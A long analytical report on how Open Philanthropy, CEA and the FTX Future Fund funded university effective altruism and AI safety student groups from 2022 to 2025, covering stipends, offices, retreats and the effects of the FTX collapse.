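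Open Philanthropy did not break down the $5.9 million total by EA, AI safety and other groups. Most entries on the list give the university but not the kind of group that received the money. AI Safety Groningen, in the Netherlands, is the only entry identified as an AI safety group, though other universities on the list, such as Georgia Tech, also had one. Describing the whole total as spending on AI safety clubs would therefore be wrong.

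Open Philanthropy's campus spending included grants to organizations, which were separate from the fellowship. The London grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact*, for example, also paid for a coworking space and followed an earlier grant of November 2022.

### How much credit groups deserved

Zabel based her argument for paying organizers well on evidence that student groups had already brought good people into the field. She reported that survey respondents, on the measure she thought most suitable, gave EA groups 6–7% of all the credit they gave to EA and related sources for the paths they were on. Two-thirds to three-quarters of that share went to student groups, or about 4–5% of the total.

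That share is larger than it may sound, because the credit was split many ways. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked about 34 organizations, pieces of writing, and meeting places such as online forums and local groups. An equal split would have given each about 3%, and none received more than 10% on the survey's broadest measure. When respondents could name anything as a top influence on their lives, they mentioned EA groups far more often than any of the other 33 items, according to Open Philanthropy's analysis of the groups.

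The broadest measure was a points system. Respondents rated each item on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot", and could use each extreme only three times. Open Philanthropy gave every answer a number, such as −1 for a slight hindrance and 3 for ordinary help, and added the numbers up. In some versions, it gave certain respondents more weight than others. This could change the results considerably. OpenAI, for example, scored much higher in the weighted version because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate it well.

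These findings relied on respondents' memories of what had influenced them. The survey was not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, a major funder in their field, which advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking, partly for that reason. Respondents had less reason to flatter student groups, although any who had become paid organizers had some reason to think well of them.

A fair number of the respondents had founded or organized the groups they credited. Some said the group had influenced them through this role, because organizing drew them further into EA. That could be a reason to pay organizers, if clubs change the people who run them most. But people who found EA clubs are usually committed to EA already, so the club may have had little effect on their later careers, even if they sincerely remember it as important.

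Respondents mentioned 66 groups, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the points given to groups, or 53% after weighting. Open Philanthropy pointed out that these groups were older than many others and so had had more time to influence people. They also draw on students who are more likely than most to have prominent careers anyway. A new club at one of the fellowship's hundred or so other locations could not expect similar results.

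The survey's timing is a larger problem. Rose thought that most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, when volunteers ran almost all EA groups. The survey is therefore evidence that student groups can matter a good deal, but it also suggests that they can succeed with unpaid leaders. It cannot show whether the same groups would have done better with money, or whether volunteers could have kept up with the growth that funders wanted after 2020.

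The credit shares also do not subtract what would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy asked about this separately for people's main influences, but the points recorded only how much each item had helped. The funder's 2023 survey leaves this unresolved too.

### From $20 to $35 an hour

Open Philanthropy also had internal estimates of cost-effectiveness. Zabel said that they were rough, and hard to share because they contained sensitive judgements about the value of particular kinds of work and about how the funder expected to divide its money between causes. She instead gave a hypothetical example, in which raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour makes a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than median. She was fairly confident that this would be worth the money, other risks aside.

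For an organizer who works 300 hours a year, the raise costs $4,500. A funder that gives it to 20 organizers, each with their own group, spends $90,000 and can expect one more very strong group. The raise is therefore worthwhile if a very strong group is worth over $90,000 more than a median one.

Zabel suggested that a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. If a very strong group has five and a median group has two, the $90,000 buys three additional strong members at $30,000 each. This is cheap if each will spend a career on a problem the funder considers among the most important in the world.

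The price rises quickly under less favourable assumptions. Some of those members would have entered the field without the club. Most groups have several organizers, and Bergal encouraged them all to apply, so a higher rate would usually go to more than one person. The effect on quality might also be smaller than 5 points. The table adds these changes one at a time, using invented but plausible numbers.

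| Assumption added at each step | What one changed career must be worth |
|---|---|
| One organizer, a 5-point rise, three additional strong members | $30,000 |
| Only one in four of those members would otherwise have stayed out of the field | $120,000 |
| Four organizers receive the raise | $480,000 |
| The chance of a very strong group rises by 1 point instead of 5 | $2.4 million |

The grantmakers might have accepted even the last figure. CEA had assumed that one of the most valuable roles was worth $2 million a year, and at that rate a little over a year of work would cover the cost. Somebody who values a changed career at a few hundred thousand dollars would not accept a figure beyond the second row. If higher pay has no effect on the quality of groups, the funder gains nothing from the extra money, however valuable the careers may be.

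Much therefore depends on whether pay improves groups, and the evidence for that was thin. Zabel's main reason was that results differed greatly between universities, even among the best, which she took as a sign that moderate differences between organizers matter. Organizers probably matter, but the groups also differed in age and in the students they could recruit, and the survey didn't separate these causes. Even if it had, good organizers might have been good for reasons unrelated to their pay.

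Higher pay could plausibly attract a capable student who would otherwise take a better-paid job, let someone who needs an income give up other work to spend time on the group, or make an existing organizer take the role more seriously. Zabel had heard many anecdotes of promising people who were discouraged by low offers, some of whom chose paths that seemed less valuable to her. Those anecdotes support raising pay where it is low enough to drive people away, but they are weaker evidence for paying more to a student who is already happy to organize for $20 an hour.

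Even if Bergal is right that people do better work when paid than when unpaid, raising pay from $20 to $35 might not improve their work further. A direct test would have offered similar applicants different rates and had someone who did not know the rates assess their groups. Bergal and Zabel cited no such test. Open Philanthropy later gathered survey answers about stipends, but asking people whether money affects their work is a weaker test than varying their pay.

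The same $4,500 could instead pay a second organizer for 225 hours at the old rate of $20 an hour. For a small group with one overworked leader, that might do more good than a raise. Zabel's example compares the raise with keeping the money, but if a funder could spend the money in other ways, the raise has to do more good than those uses too.

Zabel presented higher pay as an experiment worth trying for a few years and was not sure it would have the effect she described. The later undergraduate rates of $21 to $27 an hour were much closer to the bottom of her example than to the top. For 300 hours, an organizer at $27 would cost $2,400 less than one at $35. Open Philanthropy did not explain the change in its published terms. It may reflect tighter budgets or a different view of what students needed, so it is not good evidence that the experiment failed.

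### What worried the funder

When Bergal and Zabel announced the programme, they also published their doubts about it. One was that generous pay would attract people who did not share Open Philanthropy's goals. Zabel did not object to mercenary motives in principle, saying "we're funding work, not feelings". Organizers' motives would have mattered much less if her team could have measured each group's results accurately.

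Zabel's team had to rely partly on organizers' motivation. She expected that people who cared about the goals would be more likely to stay focused, and less likely to leave suddenly for a better offer or quietly start using the group for another purpose. She also valued the trust that comes from working towards the same goal. She hoped that hiring more staff would limit how many applicants got money by pretending to share the funder's aims.

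*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the charity 80,000 Hours to careers in recruiting and training people for the field, gives a further reason to care about motives. It describes dedication to the cause as critical because a deeply committed person will find it easier to inspire others. Students may notice when the person leading their discussion group is only there for the money.

Wanting organizers who share the funder's goals is in some tension with wanting organizers who are truth-seeking. A student who studies the arguments carefully and concludes that the risk from AI is small has done what Bergal asked for, but is a less obvious choice for funding. A funder can tolerate such people, and Bergal plainly hoped for independent thinkers, but an applicant who needs the stipend may still decide not to risk disagreeing with the funder.

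Zabel also accepted that the spending might look frivolous even if it was cost-effective. Her team would generally rather explain an unusual decision than avoid a good one for fear of disapproval, and she thought this had worked fairly well, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most to its goals. Explaining was difficult in this case because the internal estimates that might have persuaded a sceptic were what she found hardest to share, so a student defending a stipend to classmates would have had only the general argument to offer.

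Zabel was also concerned about moving into a new area with too few people. Open Philanthropy had set aside less staff time for student groups than CEA had, and slow decisions could delay important projects. It referred organizers to CEA, the Global Challenges Project and others for training and retreats. Zabel hoped these organizations would fill the gap and thought it healthy to have several of them, but admitted she had no great answer beyond confidence that her team would catch up.

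Bergal added that Open Philanthropy might be too cautious or too lax in choosing whom to support. If weak organizers do little lasting harm, because promising students get involved later anyway and unsuitable ones drift away, it should have funded more people. If it was too lax, its organizers might be driving away the most promising students and damaging the trust that had made cooperation easy. To find out, the funder would have to hear from students who had tried a group and left, most of whom its 2020 survey had missed.

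## Offices, retreats and event budgets, 2022 to 2025

Although stipends caused most of the argument about campus groups, Open Philanthropy's largest campus grants were for offices and running costs. Most of that money was for groups at Harvard and MIT. Groups elsewhere usually had far less to spend.

### An ordinary group's year

A typical student group needs a few thousand dollars a year. Between August 2023 and June 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave 52 EA groups $122,077 for items such as snacks, books and roller banners, an average of about $2,350 each, according to its *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team been Up to?* CEA's *Group Support Grants* lists default amounts of $400 to $1,500 a year for a small group, $1,500 to $4,500 for a medium one and $4,500 to $9,000 for a large one. Groups could also apply to Open Philanthropy until the end of 2024, so some had more to spend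 than CEA's average suggests.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 range of $2,000 to $10,000 is the best guide to AI safety groups' budgets, because its earlier upper figure of $40,000 also covered effective altruism (EA) groups.

Food can use up much of a budget this size. Dinner for 50 students at eight weekly meetings costs $4,000 at an assumed $10 a head. The Harvard and MIT course in autumn 2022 ran for ten weeks, so feeding 100 people a week at the same price would have cost $10,000.

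A single retreat can cost more than everything else a small group does in a year. Open Philanthropy gave $11,850 for a joint retreat of the EA groups at Swarthmore, Haverford and Bryn Mawr, three colleges near Philadelphia. That is five times the average CEA grant, although three groups shared it.

Some groups outside Harvard and MIT also had larger budgets. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave about $39,000 for the EA group and the new AI safety group at Berkeley in 2022–23, according to *UC Berkeley's EA group & new AI Safety group 22-23 funding* on Longterm Wiki, which collects grant records. The money covered the lead student organizer's salary as well as food and marketing. In December 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended £24,551 (then about $31,000) for student group expenses at the University of Cambridge in England. Good Ventures raised the recorded amount to $50,006 in September 2025,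 according to its *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*.

Open Philanthropy also gave Kuhan Jeyapragasan $250,000 to travel between American universities and support their EA groups. He could pay organizers for their time and cover the groups' expenses. Unlike staff at a distant foundation, he could watch a group at work before deciding what to give it.

### What the Harvard and MIT groups received

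The AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT had much larger budgets. Most of their money came through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses and outreach and supports both groups. For their first office, however, Open Philanthropy recommended a $250,000 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism to rent and refurbish a temporary space for the Harvard AI Safety Team for one year. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* dates the award to August 2022.

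The table lists this grant and later ones. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* and two other notices with the same heading give exact dates for the three largest grants. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of several smaller grants give no award date, so "probably" marks an estimated date.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $250,000 | Temporary office for the Harvard group, one year | Longterm Wiki |
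| Probably 2023 | $143,751 | Office rent for MIT AI Alignment | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably March 2023 | $151,678 | Office lease for the Harvard group | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | AI safety education and outreach for Harvard students | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | Operating costs and office space for MIT AI Alignment | Good Ventures |
| Probably December 2023 | $66,950 | Workshop for organizers of AI groups | Good Ventures |
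| 2024 | $78,000 | Another workshop for organizers of AI groups | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of both groups | Good Ventures |
| Unknown | $387,741 | CBAI's outreach and courses, including support for both groups | Open Philanthropy |

Judging by the order of the grants, Harvard's $151,678 lease probably dates from March 2023. It followed a grant from February 2023, and Harvard's November 2023 grant followed one from March. MIT's office most likely dates from 2023, because its organizers complained in late 2022 that they had none.

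Without the two workshops and the undated outreach grant, the total is just under $2.9 million. The Harvard and MIT grants of late 2023 add up to $1,162,470, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave the two groups together in October 2024. If each round covered about a year, the groups cost nearly $1.2 million a year combined.

The groups enrolled about 130 people in their introductory course in autumn 2022. At 130 people a term and two terms a year, $1.17 million a year would come to $4,500 per place. But the groups also ran retreats and supported student research, and the grant notices don't break the money down by activity or separate rent and food from wages. Some of the "operating costs" may therefore have paid nonprofit staff, so the whole sum should not count as group expenses.

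### What an office adds to a classroom

Many universities lend student clubs a classroom for free, usually for an hour or two at a time, which is enough for a discussion group. An office stays open between meetings, so a student can come in to work on something else and end up talking about AI with an older member. The Harvard organizers valued their office for this kind of contact. An office also gives a group space to keep its books and host a visiting researcher for the afternoon.

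The cost is easier to establish than the benefit. If 30 students used Harvard's first office regularly, the $250,000 grant, which included the refurbishment, came to more than $8,000 per student. With ten regular users, it would have come to $25,000 each. A group that books rooms by the hour can stop booking them when attendance falls.

The main evidence that an office keeps members involved is the organizers' own comparison of retention at Harvard and at MIT, which had no office in 2022. The two groups also had different leaders and students, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to the office. After MIT's group got an office, its organizers could make a somewhat better comparison, between retention before and after the move, but the group was also receiving other new money at about the same time.

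Georgia Tech's free conference room may provide much of what a rented office does, if members can use it outside scheduled meetings. A group with sympathetic professors could look for a similar room before asking a donor to pay for a lease.

### The Harvard Square coworking space

The most expensive campus project was an EA office planned for the middle of Harvard Square. Ahmid and Michel announced it in May 2022 in *Do you want to work in the new Boston EA office* and expected it to open in the first half of 2023. Kaleem Ahmid managed the project for Effective Ventures, the charity that CEA was part of.

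Ahmid and Michel planned an office with two sections. One would have meeting rooms, event space and desks for students from Harvard and other nearby universities, along with offices for people who did outreach full-time. The other would hold about 40 professionals. Ahmid and Michel hoped a very good office would attract talented EA members to Boston, where they could share ideas with students. They were also considering a semester-long fellowship for visitors who would work in the office and talk to many students.

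Location was a large part of the argument. Most Harvard undergraduates lived within a five-minute walk, and MIT was 15 minutes away by subway. Ahmid and Michel also mentioned the airport, which had direct flights to San Francisco, London, Washington, New York and Nassau, in the Bahamas, where FTX was based.

The plan was to put professionals and students in one building so that they would meet, but Ahmid and Michel promised a reasonably clear separation between the sections, perhaps on different floors. This would have protected the professionals from interruption. It would also have left much of the contact to organized events, which a group can hold in a hired room without sharing a building.

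In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $8,875,000 over five years to lease and refurbish an office that would have room for about 50 people working at EA organizations or related projects. That is $35,500 per place per year, including building work. The calculation doesn't count students who came only for events, so the cost per user could have been lower.

A further grant of $7,644,020 followed in April 2023, after the FTX collapse, according to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA*. Open Philanthropy said both grants went to the same organization, which changed its name from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to Effective Ventures between the two. The project that supports student groups kept the CEA name.

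It is unclear whether the 2023 money added to the 2022 grant or replaced it. Open Philanthropy wrote that the later award "follows" the earlier one, its usual wording for successive grants, which suggests an addition. But both awards were for a five-year lease and refurbishment of an office for about 50 people, which would fit the 2023 figure being a revised budget. The total commitment was $7.6 million (about $30,600 a place each year) if the 2023 award replaced the first, or $16.5 million (about $66,100 a place each year) if it was an addition.

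The grant descriptions don't mention students, but *Effective Ventures Harvard Square Renovation*, the design firm Corgan's account of the job, says the client wanted to attract undergraduates and graduate students from Harvard and MIT. Corgan joined parts of three historic buildings whose floors were at different heights. It added a café that could hold events, a podcast studio, a meditation room and a sofa in the style of a conversation pit. The lighting followed the body's daily rhythm to suit people who worked unusual hours, and nearly all the materials were vegan.

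One reader of the original announcement asked for news in January 2023, March 2023 and June 2024. That June, Ahmid replied that it "didn't pan out, unfortunately", and gave no reason.

The space was finished. On 31 October 2024, a furnished office of 16,821 square feet came onto the market in the Abbot, a building in Harvard Square. LoopNet's *The Abbot* advertised it as a "brand new" sublease with 14 private offices, a café and a podcast studio. The listing did not name the tenant, but the landlord's page, Regency Centers' *The Abbot*, lists CEA as the tenant of a unit of exactly that size. The two pages give different floors for it. Corgan's figure of 14,382 square feet is smaller, possibly because landlords often count a share of the common areas.

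CEA had apparently paid to build an office and then tried to pass it on to another tenant unused. It was still on the landlord's plan in March 2026, according to Regency Centers, and a five-year lease that began around the time of the first grant would run until 2027. A subtenant may have taken over some of the rent, and the donor may have recovered some of its money, so the final loss could be well below the sums Open Philanthropy announced.

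The $143,751 and $151,678 grants for the MIT and Harvard groups' offices together came to about a thirtieth of the 2022 grant for the Harvard Square office. Both groups already had members to use the space. The Harvard Square office depended on attracting professionals to Boston and on the building still being wanted when the work was done.

### Retreats and workshops

A student has little chance to pursue an objection in a two-hour weekly discussion. Over a three-day retreat, the same student can raise it with several people, hear about their jobs and ask one of them for advice. Critics later charged that retreats this intense could manipulate students.

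When Bergal and Zabel launched their fellowship in 2022, they identified two kinds of event that nobody was clearly responsible for: training for organizers, and meetings between professionals and promising new members whom organizers recommended. A small club would struggle to hold the second kind, because a researcher is more likely to travel to meet 30 selected students than five.

The Global Challenges Project came to fill part of this gap. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $687,589 for EA movement-building, including a summer programme for EA group leaders and a mentorship scheme, according to Longterm Wiki's *Global Challenges Project*. Open Philanthropy's next two grants to the project were for student workshops. In March 2024 it recommended the $441,000 mentioned earlier, and in November it added $496,000.

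*Apply to attend a Global Challenges Project workshop in 2025* (LNE, 2024) advertised six three-day workshops in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley. Students paid $35, including meals and accommodation, and could request help with travel if they couldn't otherwise attend. The project sent them introductory reading beforehand. At the workshops, students covered the basics of AI safety and biosecurity, talked to people who worked in those fields and got career advice. The workshops were open to students who thought the subjects were worth considering but did not know how much priority to give them.

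Attendance was typically 20 to 35, according to *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, an advertisement for one of the Oxford events. Six workshops of that size would reach 120 to 210 students. If the November 2024 grant paid for those six and nothing else, each workshop cost about $83,000, or $2,400 to $4,100 a student. Ticket sales would have brought in at most $7,350. The true cost could differ, because the project may have had other donors or spent some of the grant on other work.

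At $3,000 a student, a workshop programme costs $300,000 per career changed if it changes the career of one attendee in a hundred, or $30,000 if it changes one in ten. Organizers would need to follow students for years and compare them with similar students who did not attend to know which figure is closer. Narrowly rejected applicants might make a reasonable comparison group, although some of them would attend a later workshop.

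Organizers usually have only feedback from soon after the event. Participants in the Harvard and MIT retreats of 2022 reported that they had become more likely to work on AI safety, but people often leave an absorbing weekend with plans they later drop. CEA's August 2024 retreat for organizers at selected American universities scored 9.5 for how likely attendees were to recommend it. That score shows that they enjoyed the retreat or found it useful, but not that their groups improved. CEA also had a more concrete result from its retreats, a participant who was collaborating on research with the computer scientist David Bau. It still described retreats as among its more expensive and time-consuming activities and planned to think hard about how to improve them.

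The $66,950 and $78,000 grants to CBAI each paid for a multi-day workshop for organizers of university AI groups. An organizer with no experienced colleague on campus can learn there how others run a course or handle a difficult member. What one organizer learns may reach dozens of students, so if the training works, a $78,000 workshop could cost less per student than a retreat for ordinary members.

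Overnight retreats carry risks that evening meetings don't, particularly when some guests can help students get jobs or grants. To get money for such events from Open Philanthropy, organizers had to promise in its application form, *University Group Funding*, to read CEA's advice on retreats and to have a code of conduct that covered sexual misconduct. They also had to tell participants whom to contact about a problem. These are sensible minimum rules, but a student organizer would still have to apply them, sometimes to a friend or to a professional whom the group was trying to impress.

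Some events reached beyond students. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $140,000 for a three-day conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking). According to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, members of the Harvard group ran it with the university's Berkman Klein Center for researchers, policymakers and public intellectuals.

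After Open Philanthropy stopped offering new stipends to undergraduates, it kept paying for retreats, event food and sometimes offices. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, acknowledged that this spending was also unusual at some universities, but thought its benefits compared better with its costs than those of stipends did. He gave no figures. A dinner or retreat benefits everyone who comes, so an organizer may find it easier to defend to classmates than a personal stipend.

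### How few universities received most of the money

Based on the dates estimated above, the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups received about $1.7 million for offices, outreach and running costs by the end of 2023. That equals 29% of what Open Philanthropy gave organizers at about 110 places through the fellowship up to April 2024. The average was about $850,000 per group, compared with a little over $50,000 per place. Harvard is also on the fellowship's list but MIT is not, so someone who read only the list would think MIT's students received nothing.

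Each of the two grants for the Harvard Square office was larger than the fellowship's $5.9 million total. The grants supported EA work in general and mostly funded desks for professionals, so they don't belong in a total for AI safety clubs. But they were part of the same effort to reach Harvard and MIT students.

Funders had reasons to favour a few universities. Harvard's EA group was one of four that together received nearly half the credit given to groups in the 2020 survey. Boston also had researchers and EA organizations, so students there could meet professionals without flying. A funder that expects a few exceptional people to matter most will look for them at selective universities.

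The survey measured what groups had achieved in total, though, and whether to give Harvard another half a million dollars depends on what the extra money would add. The $1.17 million grant of October 2024 would have covered about 500 grants of $2,350, the average size of CEA's grants to EA groups. There may not have been 500 AI safety groups worth funding, but a new club might gain more from its first $2,350 than a well-staffed group with a large budget would gain from another $2,350.

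Workshops spread the money more widely, because students from colleges with no group could apply. The 2025 series offered travel support to students from the Americas, Europe, Africa and Oceania, though the eligible regions varied by event. None of the six events offered it to students travelling from Asia, although Open Philanthropy had paid organizers in Hanoi, Delhi, Tokyo and Manila.

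## The FTX collapse and what was cut, November 2022 to 2024

Open Philanthropy made most of its large grants to the Harvard and MIT groups after November 2022, when the other big longtermist funder, the FTX Future Fund, disappeared. The Future Fund depended on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who controlled the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the hedge fund Alameda Research. He and other executives used billions of dollars of FTX customers' money to cover Alameda's losses. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison (Fortune, 2024).

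*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the Future Fund had existed for less than nine months and did not disclose an endowment. By June 2022 it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments. FTX's charities said they had donated $190 million in total, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022). Further giving depended on Bankman-Fried and his colleagues staying rich. After the bankruptcy, FTX's customers and other creditors had first claim on the remaining assets.

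### What the Future Fund gave to campuses

In July 2022, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, announced public lists of the fund's grants and "regrants". Regrants were awards chosen by outside people to whom the fund had given budgets. These entries on the lists were the most relevant to campus groups:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $13,940,000 | General support, including conferences, student groups and online resources |
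| ML Safety Scholars | $490,000 | Nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students |
| EffiSciences | $135,000 | Promoting research on AI safety, biosecurity and climate change to French students and academics |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000 | Second operations employee, to help support university research groups |
| Fiona Pollack | $30,000 | Six months' salary for work with Harvard students |
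| Akash Wasil | $26,000 | Support for students who wanted to work on the world's most pressing problems |

*What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, an article by Scott and Wall-Feng in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that Pollack co-founded the Harvard AI Safety Team in 2022. The fund's description of her regrant does not mention AI, so the money may have covered effective altruism work too. Her regrant and Wasil's totaled $56,000, about what Open Philanthropy's fellowship spent on an average university or city.

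CEA's grant was far larger, but the fund did not specify how much was for students. The grant was more than twice what CEA planned to spend on all its groups in 2022, so most of it was probably for other work.

One American recipient, guessing from the numbers in online groups and forums, told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000 each. Hundreds would be a surprisingly large share of the 262 awards made by June, many of which went to organizations and established researchers. But FTX's lawyers later counted more than 1,200 charitable donations by the whole FTX group, so the guess could be right. Even if it is, many of the students may have received money for research or tuition and had nothing to do with running a club.

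### Unpaid promises and demands for repayment

The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day of the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably not honour many of its commitments. Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, was waiting for a $158,000 grant to cover his fees and living costs, but it never came. Howcroft reported that his college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other money, and that he left the next day. Kettnaker was a researcher, but an organizer who had turned down other work because of a promised grant would have faced the same problem.

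People who had already received grants worried about having to give the money back. Howcroft explained that American bankruptcy law could require them to return payments made in the 90 days before the filing. That period began in mid-August 2022, so it covered grants paid for the new academic year. Some recipients also felt uneasy about keeping money that might have been stolen.

Returning FTX money voluntarily was also complicated. In a discussion of *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, a commenter advised people to see a bankruptcy lawyer and perhaps a tax lawyer, because the tax consequences might depend on whether they repaid before the end of the year. A student who had spent a stipend on rent would have had to find money for both the repayment and any legal advice.

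In April 2023 Mark Felger, a lawyer whom about a dozen large recipients had contacted, told Howcroft that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. In *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 update from Open Philanthropy's legal team, Molly wrote that many people with grants under $50,000 had since received letters asking for the money. FTX's lawyers had pursued the largest donations first and had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. They had concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would cost more than it would recover.

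The deadline for FTX to sue grant recipients passed in November 2024, and a demand letter did not count as a lawsuit. Molly's later post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, explained that recipients should be safe unless FTX had already filed a complaint against them or they had agreed to extend the deadline. A recipient in New Zealand replied that claims under another country's law might still be possible, but thought it unlikely that anyone would pursue a small grant. Another recipient had given the whole grant to global health and poverty charities. Students with small grants had lived with the risk of a lawsuit for two years, though most probably never had to repay anything.

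Larger organizations did repay their FTX money, and BERI returned all of it. Effective Ventures, CEA's parent body, repaid $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. Its British charity, which was under investigation at the time, contributed $4.3 million of this, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024).

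Effective Ventures said the settlement used money that had come from FTX or that other donors had agreed to use for this purpose. New donations to CEA would not go towards it, so the repayment did not necessarily reduce student groups' funding. Effective Ventures hired a law firm, Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, so outsiders could not check how thorough the investigation was.

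Effective Ventures also decided to turn CEA, 80,000 Hours and its other projects into independent organizations over the next one to two years, so that less of the movement would be concentrated in one legal entity. This reorganization was a response to FTX, but it did not in itself cut any project's budget. The loss of FTX's money cannot by itself explain the decision to give up the unused Harvard Square office, because Open Philanthropy made its second large grant for the office after the collapse.

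### Why so much depended on Open Philanthropy

The EA Infrastructure Fund stopped accepting most applications from university groups in August 2022, about three months before FTX's bankruptcy, so the collapse did not cause the change. The fund said organizers would have to seek renewals elsewhere after 18 August and referred them to Open Philanthropy's "new" fellowship.

The fund had been short of staff for months, and its managers thought Open Philanthropy could fund the same groups. They also believed that student organizers greatly influenced the movement's culture, and that a funder with more time to think about strategy should choose them. They expected the switch to make selection stricter. The fund had accepted just under 85% of university applications, compared with about 68% at Open Philanthropy. If both received similar applications, about 17 in every 100 applicants would lose funding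 because of the switch.

The fund continued to support multi-university projects, organizations that helped student groups, and individuals who needed support such as laptops or training. It would also still consider groups that Open Philanthropy would not. But its managers recognized that one funder would now make most decisions about campus groups, so a single mistake could affect many of them.

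In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants, including those for AI safety and for growing the EA community. It had no money invested in FTX. Holden Karnofsky, who announced the pause, explained that many projects that had lost FTX's support would now turn to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's own resources had shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, while the number of people seeking grants had grown. It would therefore have to fund a smaller share of applicants and needed time to decide how much smaller.

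Organizers could still apply during the pause, but most would have to wait for a decision. Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments and made some urgent grants, especially small ones that were very likely to meet the new standard. A student already awarded a stipend for the year would therefore still be paid, but one who needed a renewal for the spring term might have worried for a few weeks about whether it would come.

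The pause lasted until about the end of December. In January 2023 Karnofsky explained the new standard in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, and some made by FTX's funders, by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything above a given line.

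To decide what they could afford, they considered how long the available capital would last at different rates of spending. Assuming a 5% return after inflation, spending 8% of the initial capital each year would exhaust it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% would exhaust it in about 50. Karnofsky chose the cutoff for funding, relying a good deal on intuition. Staff would fund the top four tiers, and the fifth under some conditions, such as when a grant did not take too long to investigate.

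By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grants fell in the top four tiers and 70% in the top five. Karnofsky estimated that about 55% would still have qualified. But he expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because Open Philanthropy now had more good projects to choose from. So an organizer could have found it much harder to get a grant even while the funder was spending as much as before.

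Small student grants may have been particularly vulnerable. Checking references for a $6,000 stipend can take as long as for a $60,000 one, so the condition about investigation time would count against a borderline student application. Readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full ranking, which the announcement did not include. The overall percentages do not show how student groups ranked against research institutes or policy organizations.

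### Was campus funding slashed?

People often say that campus groups faced deep cuts after FTX collapsed. The table compares the main sources of money before and after.

| Source | Before | After | Was FTX responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | $132 million for all causes by June 2022 | Nothing | Yes |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | Funded many university groups | Funded only a few exceptions | No, it withdrew three months earlier |
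| CEA's campus jobs and internships | Launched in late 2021 | Closed | No, CEA closed them seven months earlier |
| Open Philanthropy's organizer fellowship | Began in 2022 | Continued under a higher standard | Partly responsible for the higher standard |
| Open Philanthropy's support for the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups | $250,000 | About $2.6 million by October 2024 | Support grew despite the collapse |

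The fellowship matters most for ordinary groups, but its finances are the hardest to judge. Open Philanthropy published only a combined total for 2022 to April 2024, so readers can't tell whether spending fell after November 2022. A rise in applicants could also have left each group with less money, even if total spending stayed the same.

CEA put its support for university groups at about $20,000 per campus in 2022, and its expense grants averaged $2,350 per group in 2023–24. The first figure covered its support in general, while the second covered only items such as food and books for EA groups. Open Philanthropy had also taken over responsibility for leading universities in between, so the difference of nearly 90% does not show a cut of that size.

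CEA narrowed its group accelerator to newly founded groups for similar reasons. Its participation figures from before and after FTX's collapse therefore can't be compared (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023, *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*).

The FTX collapse damaged other fundraising for EA. In the first nine months of 2023, donations through EA Funds, the platform that includes the EA Infrastructure Fund, were 23% lower than in the same period of 2022, according to AnonymousEAForumAccount. The EA Infrastructure Fund raised only $480,000 between January and August. If it had still been responsible for university groups, it would probably have had to turn many of them away. People who raised money for Effective Ventures' projects reported that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about building the EA movement, but they thought fundraising for specific causes had hardly suffered.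 If they were right, that would have helped AI safety groups more than EA groups.

Campus groups lost a very rich potential donor and the expectation of rapid growth when FTX collapsed, as the common account says. But that account is wrong about the best-funded AI safety groups, which received most of their money after the collapse. The available figures do not show whether funding for a typical AI safety group rose or fell.

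### What organizers noticed on campus

Students outside the movement mostly paid little attention to the collapse. In a survey between November 2022 and February 2023, only 13 of the 233 students who had heard of EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked about it. In May 2023, CEA asked university organizers how worried they were about their group's reputation on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organizers mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn.

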